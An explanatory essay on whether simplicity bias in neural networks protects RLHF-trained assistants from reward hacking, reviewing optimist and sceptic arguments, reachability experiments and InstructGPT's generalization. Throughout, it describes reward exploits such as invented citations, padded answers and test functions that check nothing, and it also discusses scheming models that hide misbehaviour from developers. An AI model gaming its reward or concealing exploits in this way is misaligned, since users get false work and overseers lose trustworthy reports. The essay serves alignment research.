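# Evidence from RLHF-trained assistants that simplicity bias protects against reward exploits

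## How assistants are trained, and why simplicity is said to protect them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Companies use it to turn language models, which are neural networks trained to predict how text continues, into assistants such as ChatGPT that answer questions and follow instructions. People cannot judge every output a model produces during training, so a second network learns to predict their judgements and does most of the grading. Its predictions are sometimes wrong, so the model can earn a high grade without doing what the user wanted.

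Some researchers think the danger of reward exploits is smaller than it looks. They argue that neural networks tend to learn simple things, and that doing a task as intended is simpler than exploiting the grader. They take the mostly good behaviour of RLHF-trained assistants as confirmation. Sceptics answer that the assistants may have behaved well only because they were not yet able to find more complex exploits.

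### Demonstrations, comparisons, reinforcement

RLHF has three steps. First, people write good answers to sample requests, called demonstrations, and the developers train the language model to imitate them. The trained model is a policy, a probability distribution over outputs, that favours the kind of text an assistant would write.

Next, the policy produces two or more answers to the same request and people mark the one they prefer. The developers use these comparisons to train the reward model, a network that takes a request and an answer and returns a number. The usual recipe assumes that the gap between two scores fixes the odds of a human choice:

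P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores, and training adjusts the reward model until the probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

The last step is the reinforcement learning proper. The policy answers fresh requests, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. No person looks at most of them. Developers usually also charge the policy for drifting away from its starting point, so that training maximizes

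average reward − β × KL divergence

where the KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy, and β sets the price of moving. A policy that maximized this perfectly would give each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β). Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, describe such training as Bayesian inference: the starting policy is the prior, and the reward is evidence that shifts it.

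Suppose that people comparing answers tended to prefer those that named a source, because such answers were more often correct. The reward model learns to score answers higher when they name a source, but it cannot check that the source exists. Suppose a user then asks when a certain bridge opened, and the right year without a source scores 2.0 while a wrong year with a made-up book title scores 2.5. According to the formula, 62% of people would prefer the wrong answer, although nobody who tried to find the book would. With β at 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds of the false answer against the true one by e^5, or about 148. If the starting policy gave the false answer once for every thousand true ones, the trained policy would give it about once for every seven.

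An exploit, or reward hack, is behaviour that earns reward through a flaw in the scoring, like the made-up title; giving the right year is the honest solution. Training optimizes the proxy reward, which is the reward model's score, while the gold reward is whatever score researchers take to represent what people really want. A simple exploit takes one easy change to the output, such as making up a title or padding an answer for a reward model that scores long answers higher. A convoluted exploit needs many coordinated steps or specific knowledge of the scorer. For example, an agent might find the file where a test program records its results and edit it. Reward can reinforce either kind only if the policy produces it often enough during training, a condition called reachability.

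### Simplicity bias and its price

A vast number of functions fit any finite set of training examples. Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural network training to settle on the simpler ones. Belrose and Pope cite a network that Caballero and colleagues trained in 2022 on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums. Nearly every function that gets the 992 right fails on the rest, yet the network generalized to problems outside its training set. Networks can also represent the functions that fail. Goldstein and colleagues, whose work the same essay describes, found many bad solutions by rewarding an image classifier for failing on held-out data. These solutions had near-perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 53%, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training passed close to them but reached 98.5% test accuracy.

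More direct measurements exist for small networks. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, repeatedly drew random weights for a network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. There are 2^128 possible functions of this kind, so if all were equally likely, none should appear twice. Some appeared many times, mostly those whose table of outputs compresses well. Mingard and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, examined how training affects this preference. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training algorithm, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. On small classification tasks, the probability that SGD arrived at a given function closely tracked the probability that random weights that fit the training data would compute it.

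There is also a theoretical result, the Levin bound, on which a function's prior probability falls exponentially with the length of the shortest program that computes it. In *Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report on whether training would produce deceptive models, Carlsmith suspects that the bound is nearly uninformative, since on one reading it holds for any distribution over weights. He finds the experiments more substantive because they measure complexity independently of probability. That seems right, though the experiments used a network with seven inputs, which is far simpler than an assistant.

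Simplicity bias also has a drawback. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues (2020) joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs of cars and trucks, so that either half of the image was enough to predict the label. The networks learned the digits and ignored the vehicles, and when the researchers scrambled the digits, accuracy fell to chance. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay mentions a similar case from reinforcement learning. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level, and the agent learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed this, which is encouraging, but someone first had to notice what was wrong with the levels.

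These results apply fairly directly to the bridge example, because it is easier to detect whether an answer names a source than whether it is true, just as the digit is easier to detect than the vehicle. A reward model with a simplicity bias may well learn to reward answers for naming a source rather than for being true. The bias that is supposed to keep the policy honest can therefore cause the flaw in the reward model.

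### The argument, and who makes it

Set out in steps, the optimists' argument runs:

1. Among the solutions that fit the training signal, neural network training favours simple ones.
2. Helping people as intended is a simpler solution than most exploits.
3. So RLHF should land on helpfulness.

This is a reconstruction. The people usually associated with the argument make parts of it, often for other purposes.

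Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, asserts the first step, that "gradient descent already has really strong simplicity biases". He says this in passing, while disputing a comparison with natural selection by Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, and he infers nothing from it about helpfulness. He expects helpful assistants because of the available data, arguing that developers' success in instilling a behaviour roughly follows the number of available examples of it. Yudkowsky had proposed a hard test case, an AI that copies a strawberry down to the cellular level and does nothing else of consequence. Pope answers that the world contains practically no examples of people doing this, but a great many of people acting on human values and of chatbots being helpful and honest. Because this argument relies on the number of examples, it would work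 even if helpfulness were very complicated.

Pope's advice for keeping training from going astray is to avoid rewarding bad actions. He also grants that this is hard, since developers often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly what those functions reward. The made-up book title is the kind of bad action that such a function might reward without the developers knowing.

The closest source for the second step is a joint essay by Pope and Belrose, *AI is easy to control* (2023). *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* quotes their claim that "it will be easy to instill our values into an AI", and objects that RLHF selects for outputs that make graders click the thumbs-up, which does not guarantee that the graders would approve of the system producing them. According to Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, the essay emphasizes the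 relative simplicity of humans' innate drives. But the simplicity of values does not establish that acting on them is simpler than exploiting a reward model.

The 2024 essay addresses a different problem, scheming, in which a model behaves well during training in order to pursue its own goals later. One argument for expecting scheming, the counting argument, is that many goals would motivate a schemer and few would motivate a well-behaved model, so training should more often produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning wrongly implies that neural networks memorize their training data and fail on everything else. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a May 2026 post, restates the counting argument with the condition that there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. A bias in training towards good behavior would be such a reason.

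Belrose and Pope suggest two biases of this kind. The first is that deep networks behave like ensembles of shallower ones, in which long chains of if-then reasoning are hard to implement. The second is that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer must switch its behaviour abruptly on a subtle cue. Both biases would also make many convoluted exploits less likely, but not simple ones such as attaching a source to every answer, which requires neither a chain of reasoning nor an abrupt switch.

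Defenders of the argument point to three observations about assistants trained so far. One is that helpfulness generalizes. Assistants follow kinds of instructions that were not in their training, and a commenter on the 2024 essay notes that they do so in other languages even when the instruction data were in English. Belrose and Pope argue more generally that deep learning must be biased towards networks that generalize as people want, or it would have no economic value. This is good evidence that networks can learn the honest solution broadly, but weaker evidence about cases in which an exploit earns more reward.

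Defenders also point out that overoptimization sets in gradually. Overoptimization means pushing the proxy reward so high that the gold reward levels off or falls. In experiments, the gold reward has tended to rise, flatten and then fall along a smooth curve. Defenders infer that reward models do not contain extreme exploits that slightly more optimization would uncover. This argument comes from the wider debate, and Pope's objections and the 2024 essay do not rely on it.

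Finally, convoluted exploits have been rare. Pope remarked in 2023 that GPT models, when told in a prompt that they can influence their own future training texts, do not just pick the texts that are easiest to predict. Belrose and Pope use an imaginary hospital to explain why they expect few convoluted exploits. A language model proposes N plans for an operation, and a classifier trained on past cases picks the plan least likely to end in a malpractice suit. As N grows, they argue, the system will propose that the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than propose hacking the server that computes the scores, because the classifier's most extreme scores reflect simple features of its training data. But the cleaning plan is itself a simple exploit that defeats the system's purpose, so their prediction fits badly with the conclusion that training leads to helpfulness.

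### Simpler by what measure, and for which network?

The argument depends on helpfulness being simpler than the exploits, and the first difficulty is what "simpler" means. Carlsmith separates several senses. An algorithm can be simple in the sense that a short program could replace it, though the program's length depends on the programming language. It can also be simple in the sense that the network uses few parameters for it, which is the sense he prefers. People also call an outcome simple when they only mean that it is likely, which he labels "trivial simplicity". Belrose and Pope give the same warning about their opponents' arguments, but it applies equally to the optimists' case. If "helpfulness is simpler" means that training will probably produce helpfulness, the premise repeats the conclusion.

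Program length also leaves out running time. A commenter in the discussion of the 2024 essay points out that deception takes more computation than honesty, because a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and the lie. If training penalizes slow computation, it favours honest solutions over exploits that require deliberate deceit. This argument doesn't apply to exploits such as padding answers, which don't require deceit.

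If simplicity is measured in parameters, Carlsmith estimates that the differences are tiny. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters devotes 1% of them to at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, a millionth of the whole. Even that overstates the difference, because a capable model needs the concept of honesty anyway to understand the world. All that differs is the number of parameters needed to direct behaviour at one concept the model already has rather than another. If it has 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit label can pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, the difference is at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

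Carlsmith compares schemers with other models, but the same arithmetic applies to reward exploits. A large language model can represent both "give a true answer" and "give an answer the grader will like", and acting on the second may require no more complexity. How much a small difference in simplicity matters depends on how strongly training weighs it. If a function's probability halved with every extra bit, as the Levin bound would allow, a 50-bit difference would give odds of about 10^15 to one in favor of the simpler function. If simplicity matters only because it frees parameters for other work, freeing 50 parameters makes a negligible difference. Carlsmith declines to assume that SGD selects models in proportion to their simplicity, and the experiments on small networks do not establish what happens in a large one.

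In a comment on Byrnes's post, Sam Marks applies the comparison to RLHF. If "the human was happy" and "the thumbs-up button was pressed" always went together throughout training, he thinks an AI with a rich enough picture of the world would find them about equally simple, and it is not obvious which it would come to value. He also argues, without relying on any measure of simplicity, that if the reward consistently favours looking good over being good, "good priors won't save us" unless the developers stop training early.

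This seems to be the most serious problem for the argument. Simplicity bias chooses among solutions that fit the training signal equally well, and an exploit worth worrying about fits it better. In the bridge example the true answer needs a head start of 148 to one just to break even. Raise the false answer's advantage from 0.5 to 1.0 and it needs 22,000 to one. (The prior in that formula is over answers and not over networks, but the contest between a prior and a reward is of the same kind.)

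Byrnes raises a different objection. He agrees that human innate drives are simple compared with a large trained model, but questions how this helps when nobody knows what those drives are. RLHF does not recover them in any case, because its reward model approximates the preferences of human adults. It would capture an adult's sense of humour, for example, rather than the brain signalling that he believes gives rise to laughter. He might agree that reward models capture adult preferences well, but he wants a direct argument for that claim.

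He also doubts that the argument applies to systems trained in a substantially different way from current language models, and asks Pope and Belrose to disavow their essay for such systems. Belrose, speaking only for herself in the comments, denies that their arguments depend on training being similar. She thinks they hold whenever developers align a system by directly optimizing its weights.

For RLHF-trained assistants, the question of which network is meant comes up even without a new architecture. Valle-Pérez and his colleagues measured networks with random weights, while RLHF starts from a model that has already learned from a vast amount of human writing. What that model can already do determines which changes are small for it. The writing it learned from contains many helpful explanations, as Pope says. It also contains a lot of flattery, padding and confident references to books that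 do not exist.

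## Two explanations for rare exploits, and what each predicts

Optimists think exploits are rare because honest solutions are simpler, so training disfavours exploits. Sceptics think the policy never produces the missing exploits during training, so they are never rewarded and stay absent, however much reward they would have earned.

Either explanation fits a well-behaved assistant. They disagree about what happens when a model becomes able to find the exploit.

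### What a training run can find

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied reachability with a language model as the judge, in place of a reward model. The judge compared each of the policy's answers to a maths problem with a reference answer. Each run had 300 steps, and at each step the policy gave 8 answers to each of 32 problems, or 76,800 answers per run.

Suppose the policy produces a certain exploit with probability p at each attempt. The chance that the run never contains it is

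(1 − p)^76,800 ≈ e^(−76,800p)

| Probability per attempt | Expected number in the run | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 93% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.8 | 46% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.7 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77 | practically zero |

The made-up book title in the bridge example began with a probability of about one in a thousand, so a run of this size on similar questions would produce it many times. Taking a hundred times as many samples has the same effect as multiplying p by a hundred, so an exploit that is unlikely to appear in a small experiment may be likely to appear in a company's training run.

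But a single sample is rarely enough. Lyu and colleagues trained a small language model against a judge that accepts a lone opening brace as the correct answer to 63% of problems. The policy produced this or one of 13 other kinds of degenerate answer only 5 times in 76,800, and it did not learn to exploit the judge. They also rigged a judge to accept every answer that lacked the usual box around the final result. The policy began exploiting this at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. Reachability is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on both p and how often the judge accepts the exploit. The product of the two is called exposure.

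Convoluted exploits are the hardest to reach. If an exploit has ten steps and the policy gets each step right one time in five, given that it got the earlier ones right, then p is about one in ten million and the run has a 99% chance of missing the exploit. If a better model gets each step right half the time, p rises to about one in a thousand and the exploit turns up about 75 times. The reward and any preference for simplicity are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the model's skill.

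Training can also make an unsampled exploit rarer than it was at the start. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, analysed this for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each output relative to the other outputs for the same prompt. If all the outputs in a group earn the same reward, the policy learns nothing from them. The question is how often a group contains both successes and failures, and so changes the policy, while missing some rare kind of success. With N samples, a success rate of μ and a rate of τ for the rare kind, the probability is

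(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

Plyusov and colleagues were concerned about rare correct answers, but the algorithm uses only the rewards, so the formula also applies to rewarded exploits. If half of the answers to a prompt earn the reward and 1% of all answers earn it through an exploit, a group of eight has a 92% chance of changing the policy without containing the exploit. That change can shift probability towards the rewarded answers in the group and away from rewarded answers outside it. In a simulation with 128,000 possible outputs, 10,000 of them correct, the total probability of a correct output rose at every group size, but at intermediate group sizes it became concentrated on a small part of the correct outputs.

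An exploit's rate can therefore fall during training even without simplicity bias, and from outside this looks the same as simplicity bias protecting against the exploit. The simulation treats outputs as unrelated options, though. In a real network they share parameters, so rewarding one exploit might make a related one more likely even if the policy has never produced it.

### Turner and Christiano on exploration

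Optimists also appeal to unreachability. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) used it to argue that reinforcement learning will probably not produce "reward optimizers", agents that reliably prefer reward without the task to the task without reward. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm ends up with the policy that earns the most reward, but only if the agent explores thoroughly. Turner remarks that if these theorems applied to people, everyone would end up travelling to the other side of the world to take cocaine, provided it was rewarding enough. Real agents don't explore that thoroughly, and an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

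Turner does not deny that if an AI happened to press its own reward button early in training, it would become more likely to press the button again. He advises keeping the button away from the AI until it can foresee what pressing it would do.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, disagreed in the comments on the essay. He thought that once a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outscore a policy of trying to complete the task, so gradient descent will eventually select the first. He also doubted that lack of exploration would prevent this, because unless developers are extraordinarily careful with the reward, doing the task differs from earning the reward even in intended behaviour, and the policy can learn the difference from ordinary samples.

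Turner replied with the example of an agent that has learned to collect raspberries for a reward of 1, while a blueberry worth 100 lies at the end of a maze. If the agent learns only from its own experience and never enters the maze, it is not trained to seek blueberries. If it can foresee that the blueberry would change what it wants, it may deliberately stay out. Another commenter objected that such an agent could also foresee the larger reward, and would go and get it.

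I think Christiano and Turner are each right about different exploits, roughly the simple ones and the convoluted ones. The made-up book title needs no exploration, because the policy already produces it now and then, and it doesn't need an agent that cares about reward. Finding and editing a file of test results is more like the maze. Turner's argument covers exploits of that sort, but it relies on the agent staying away from them, not on their being complicated. He also noted that he had not analysed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model may already have been trained on text about reward hacking before it receives any reward.

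### Where the explanations part

Protective simplicity and unreachability are hard to tell apart because a behaviour that is simple for a network is often one that the network already produces. They can differ, as with the lone brace, a single character that would work for every problem but that the model almost never wrote. If the brace counts as not simple for that model because its training taught it to write out solutions, this is Carlsmith's "trivial simplicity" again. Protective simplicity then becomes a claim about propensity, the rate at which the starting policy produces the exploit. A fair test needs a separate measure of simplicity, such as the number of steps an exploit takes or the number of examples a network needs to learn it.

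The explanations part once the policy samples an exploit often and the scorer rewards it. Crossing simplicity with sampling gives four cases:

| | The policy samples the exploit often | The policy rarely or never samples it |
|---|---|---|
| **The exploit is simpler than the honest solution** | Protective simplicity: it takes over. Unreachability: it takes over. | Protective simplicity: no reason for it to stay absent. Unreachability: it stays absent. |
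| **The exploit is more complex than the honest solution** | Protective simplicity: it stays rare. Unreachability: it takes over. | Protective simplicity: it stays absent. Unreachability: it stays absent. |

*SimHack* (2026) describes a coding set-up that can illustrate the top left case. The policy works on medium and hard programming problems and earns 0.5 for code that compiles, plus 3 for passing either the real tests or a weaker check. The prompt mentions that run_tests() will evaluate the solution but does not show the function, so the policy can write its own version and have the weaker check run that. A test function that checks nothing is much simpler than the solution to a hard problem. If the policy writes such functions often, both explanations predict that this behaviour will spread, so seeing it spread would not help to choose between them. Many results like this would, however,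 count against the optimists' premise that the intended behaviour is usually simpler.

If simplicity is measured by length, the run with the single brace belongs at the top right. The judge would have rewarded the exploit, and a preference for simple outputs is unlikely to have prevented it, yet the policy rarely produced it and never adopted it. This is modest evidence for unreachability, since it comes from one small model and unsophisticated exploits.

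The bottom left case is the one that matters, but two things can spoil it as a test. The first is the difference in reward between the exploit and honesty. Cotra (2022), in the appendices to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, discusses the idea that honesty comes more naturally to a network than deception. She thinks this could decide the outcome if honesty earned almost as much reward as deception, though she is far from certain. But she expects honesty to earn significantly less, because the people giving the rewards have blind spots and biases, and in that case she doubts that a small advantage in simplicity would make the difference. So if a model learns a complex exploit that earns far more reward than honesty, that refutes only a strong version of the claim that simplicity protects against exploits. A weaker version,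 that simplicity breaks ties, would survive. To test it, researchers would have to make the rewards nearly equal.

The other explanation is the KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from its starting policy. With the figures from the bridge example, ideal training multiplies the odds of the exploit by 148. An exploit that starts at one in a million therefore ends at about one in 7,000, no matter how many samples the run draws. Someone who saw it stay rare might credit simplicity when the penalty was the cause. Lyu and colleagues avoided this confusion by training without a KL penalty.

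We can't use the bottom right case to choose between the two explanations, because both predict the same result. Unfortunately, much of the good conduct of early assistants seems to belong there, at least for convoluted exploits.

### How much weak models can tell us

Suppose someone gives the two explanations even odds, then learns that a weak model has finished training without learning a certain ten-step exploit. Under protective simplicity, this outcome was nearly certain, say 99%. Under unreachability, if p was one in a million, it was at least 93% likely, because the policy had a 93% chance of never producing the exploit. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most 0.99/0.93, or about 1.06, which raises the probability of protective simplicity from 50% to at most about 52%. Testing more weak models adds little evidence if the exploit is far beyond all of them. If p were one in a billion,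 there would still be a 99% chance that none of a hundred such runs produced it.

Suppose a stronger model produces the exploit once in a hundred attempts, or 768 times in the run, and gets the reward each time. The exploit might have a 90% chance of staying rare if the protective simplicity explanation is right, and a 10% chance if the unreachability explanation is right. These figures are invented, but with similar ones, a single result would move even odds to about nine to one in favor of the explanation it supported.

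Cotra makes the same point with an analogy. Some aliens learn that a human spaceship will land on their planet in ten years and wonder whether the humans will conquer them. Experiments on mice would not tell them much. She says she made the comparison too extreme on purpose, and she thinks experiments on small models are more promising than the aliens' experiments on mice. Still, the experiments researchers had cited to her left her "fairly unmoved", because the models of the time lacked the creativity and the awareness of their own situation to play what she calls the training game, which means doing whatever earns reward instead of what the developers intended. She wrote this in 2022, and her reason for discounting the experiments gets weaker as models improve.

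Optimists and pessimists also draw different lessons from gradient descent's successes. Optimists point out that it has repeatedly worked better than theory suggested, and many conclude that theoretical arguments for expecting one kind of model over another are usually wrong and that experiments will show how to train docile models. Cotra thinks the successes show only that gradient descent is surprisingly good at producing models that earn high reward, including in new situations. She worries about cases where good conduct doesn't earn the most reward. Successes where honest work was the best way to earn reward fit both interpretations.

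She describes evidence that would shift her view. Researchers would first show that a model has some ability, such as recognizing the colour red. They would then describe a training procedure that rewards using it, predict that the model will do some other specific thing instead, such as approach purple objects, and be right. They would need to do this many times in different domains. This standard is demanding, but it has the same form as the case of the complex exploit that the policy samples often. In both, the model can do what training rewards, and the prediction is that it won't learn to.

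Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a theorem that bears on the good conduct of limited systems. In their model an agent picks a policy, the policy leads to an outcome, and the designer's true reward depends only on the outcome. The agent does not know the true reward and maximizes a proxy, which carries a limited number of bits of information about it. A constrained agent maximizes

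λ × expected proxy reward − KL divergence from a baseline

This is the RLHF objective from the previous section, with λ equal to 1/β. The baseline chooses at random among the policies that would look best to someone who knew nothing about the environment or the true reward. The theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, is that for any positive number of bits, however small, there is a proxy with at most that much information, and a λ, for which the constrained agent does better than the baseline. It assumes that the sets of policies and outcomes are finite, and that there is some chance that the baseline policies differ in true value, since otherwise choosing among them could gain nothing.

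A companion theorem covers an agent that knows its environment and maximizes the proxy without constraint. Such an agent needs a proxy with at least d/a bits of information to stay above a safety threshold. Here a is the best average chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any one chosen outcome, and d measures how far the threshold lies above the results of pursuing an arbitrary goal. If a is one in a million, the proxy needs at least a million times d bits. The proof assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing one reveals nothing about the others. A second version allows groups of outcomes to share the same value, but still assumes that the groups are independent of one another.

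If both theorems hold, a flawed reward should do good while the agent's powers are limited and harm once they are not, for reasons unrelated to simplicity. How far this applies to assistants is less clear. Goldilocks' Law guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists, so a given company's reward model may not be one. Its baseline is an ignorant policy, which Marklund and colleagues compare to an untrained network, whereas RLHF starts from a model that already knows a great deal. The optimists would surely reject the independence assumption, since they hold that networks generalize well from one situation to another. Even so, the theorem makes it harder to treat a good record under limited optimization as evidence of how the same reward would work under much stronger optimization.

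### Simple exploits and repaired ones

Simplicity bias might also be real and favour the exploits. It led the image classifiers in the previous section to rely on the digits instead of the vehicles, and it could as easily lead a policy to pad its answers instead of adding useful detail. Convoluted exploits would then be rare because the policy could already get the reward with simple ones. For example, a policy that gets full reward by writing an empty test function gains nothing from a ten-step plan. Cotra similarly suggests that attacks on the computers that record the reward may be rare because a model may consistently find it easier to raise its reward in more normal ways, which would still involve a lot of manipulation.

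This explanation predicts that when developers close the simple loopholes, the policy will move on to the next simplest exploit within its reach, while protective simplicity predicts that it will learn to do the task as intended. Lyu and colleagues ran a small version of this test by adding a rule that rejected one pattern of degenerate answer. In each of four such runs, the policy came to exploit another pattern instead. However, they had first fine-tuned the policy to produce 14 such patterns, so it already had plenty of simple alternatives.

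Patches also distort the exploit rate that outsiders observe. Marklund and colleagues note that designers can typically change a reward function to rule out a failure they have identified, although there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Suppose that 40 of every 100 training runs develop a noticeable exploit, and that developers find and fix nine out of ten of these before release. Users then encounter exploits in 4 of every 100 assistants. They would see the same rate if only 4 of every 100 runs had developed an exploit and developers had fixed none of them.

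Developers also will not repair exploits at random, since they are more likely to catch those that are frequent and easy to recognize. Cotra adds that punishing a model for an exploit after the fact may not remove the tendency behind it. The model could learn to avoid such actions only where people might find out and later correct the reward. An assistant that learned this would pass the developers' checks, so passing them would be poor evidence that honesty had been the simpler solution.

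Training records from before any repair avoid part of this problem. The experiments in *SimHack* log each sample's text and reward at every training step, with a label marking the sample as an exploit, a correct solution or neither. An exploit that becomes more common halfway through a run and later disappears would still show up in such a log. For a released assistant, outsiders would need the developer's account of what it found during training and what it changed in response.

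## InstructGPT: helpfulness that spread beyond its training data

The standard example of helpfulness that generalizes is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI trained with RLHF. In January 2022, OpenAI made them the default language models on its API, the service through which other software uses its models (*Aligning language models to follow instructions*, 2022). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made them from GPT-3, an earlier model trained only to predict text. It also describes what went wrong, which matters at least as much for the optimists' argument.

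### What the labelers preferred

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstration answers to about 13,000 prompts. For the reward model, they ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons, so the reward model learned from roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, minus ties. The reinforcement learning then used 31,000 customer prompts. The researchers trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all with the same 6-billion-parameter reward model.

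OpenAI tested the models on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of a same-sized GPT-3 85% (±3%) of the time, and still preferred them 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

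A second group of labelers, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. The researchers also divided their original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on. Since two labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, the reward models predicted a new labeler's choices nearly as well as another labeler would have. So the policy had learned more than the quirks of 40 people. It could still have learned to exploit weaknesses that most people share, because the new labelers came from the same agencies and would probably have liked a made-up book title just as much.

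The results on truthfulness are more surprising, because labelers had instructions to put helpfulness first during training. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a test of 817 short questions, models trained to grade the answers rated 69% of the largest InstructGPT's answers both true and informative, compared with 25% of GPT-3's. Human graders found gains that Ouyang and colleagues call small but significant, and in the acknowledgements they thank two researchers for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the improvement. The grading models had overrated InstructGPT even though it wasn't trained against them.

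### Instructions in French, Swedish and Python

InstructGPT is a well-known case of generalization, but the evidence for it is about a page of examples. An automatic classifier labelled about 96% of the training data as English, and Ouyang and colleagues thought the true figure might be 99% or higher. Code was also rare. The largest model could still follow some instructions in other languages and answer questions about code.

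In one example, the prompt asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more writing assignments in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Given the same request in Swedish, InstructGPT answered mostly in English and twice called the frog "the groda". Another prompt showed a short Python program and asked what a list called C was for. GPT-3 offered four multiple-choice answers, while InstructGPT explained the list in a paragraph, though not quite correctly.

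This evidence is fairly weak. The researchers write that they "do not track these behaviors quantitatively", and they chose the prompts to illustrate the point, though they did not select among the answers. They gave GPT-3 no worked examples in these comparisons, and it still answered the question about the list about half the time. They also did not show answers from the model trained only on demonstrations, so we cannot tell from the examples whether reinforcement learning or imitation produced the effect. The data also included some items in other languages, including French and Swedish. These made up 1% of the 110,000 items, or 1,100.

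### What later tests found

More systematic tests have mostly confirmed that training carries over from one language to another. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) tested reward models trained only on English comparisons. On a multilingual test, they beat reward models trained in the language being tested, and training with them raised win rates in four non-English languages by 9.5% on average.

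*Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with imitation, using reasoning problems and models with 3 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning transferred to other languages better than imitation did, by 11.7 to 34.7 points, whichever language was used in training. *GRPO Beyond English* (August 2026) trained models in one of eleven languages and tested them in all eleven. Transfer was strong for most, and training in Swahili also helped the other languages, though less. Both studies rewarded success at reasoning tasks, so they are direct evidence about transfer between languages but only indirect evidence about helpfulness. Both also found behavior similar to the Swedish frog example. In the earlier study, models trained in German did not keep to German when they reasoned and answered. In the later one, models sometimes switched languages when the prompt was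 in a language they had not been trained on.

Instruction-following also spreads to new kinds of conversation. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 900 requests, each with a long list of criteria written by experts. Its score on a test of whether a model still obeys an earlier instruction later in a conversation rose from 23.6% to 45.7%, although every training example had only one turn. The paper's explanation is that keeping track of many requirements is the same skill whether they arrive together or one by one. That is plausible, but the model still failed more than half the time. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) found smaller gains for an 8-billion-parameter model, 6.1 points on agent tasks and 7.3 on long conversations, along with losses on some tests of general ability.

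Models generalize less well to new kinds of instructions. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) tested models on output constraints that a program can check. Most did well on a small set of familiar constraints and worse on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that they had learned those particular constraints better than how to follow constraints in general. Training on a wider variety of constraints helped, and the paper supplies 29 new types for this training.

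Ouyang and colleagues had met a similar problem in 2022, when they trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of tasks with instructions. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to these two models 78% and 79% of the time, and both did worse than even the model trained on 13,000 demonstrations. The collections were weighted towards classification and short questions, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests. If networks readily inferred the rule "follow the instruction" from any set of instructions, a million examples should have been enough.

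### One rule or many habits

Optimists nevertheless consider the French frog example important. The labelers' comparisons fit a single rule, roughly "do what the prompt asks", but they also fit a collection of narrower habits, such as writing a story when someone asks for one in English and otherwise continuing the text as GPT-3 would. Both earn the same reward on English prompts. InstructGPT behaved more as if it had learned the single rule, and simplicity bias would explain why. Training the largest InstructGPT also took less than 2% of the computation that GPT-3 had needed, which fits the idea that a pretrained model needs little change to become helpful.

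Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT team, describes an extreme version of this hope in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers would collect a lot of feedback, and the model would grasp human values from those preferences well enough to apply them where nobody can check. Leike says that he was sceptical but that researchers should run the experiment.

The broad rule and the narrow habits earned equal reward, so InstructGPT is evidence only that training can favour the broader rule when rewards are equal.

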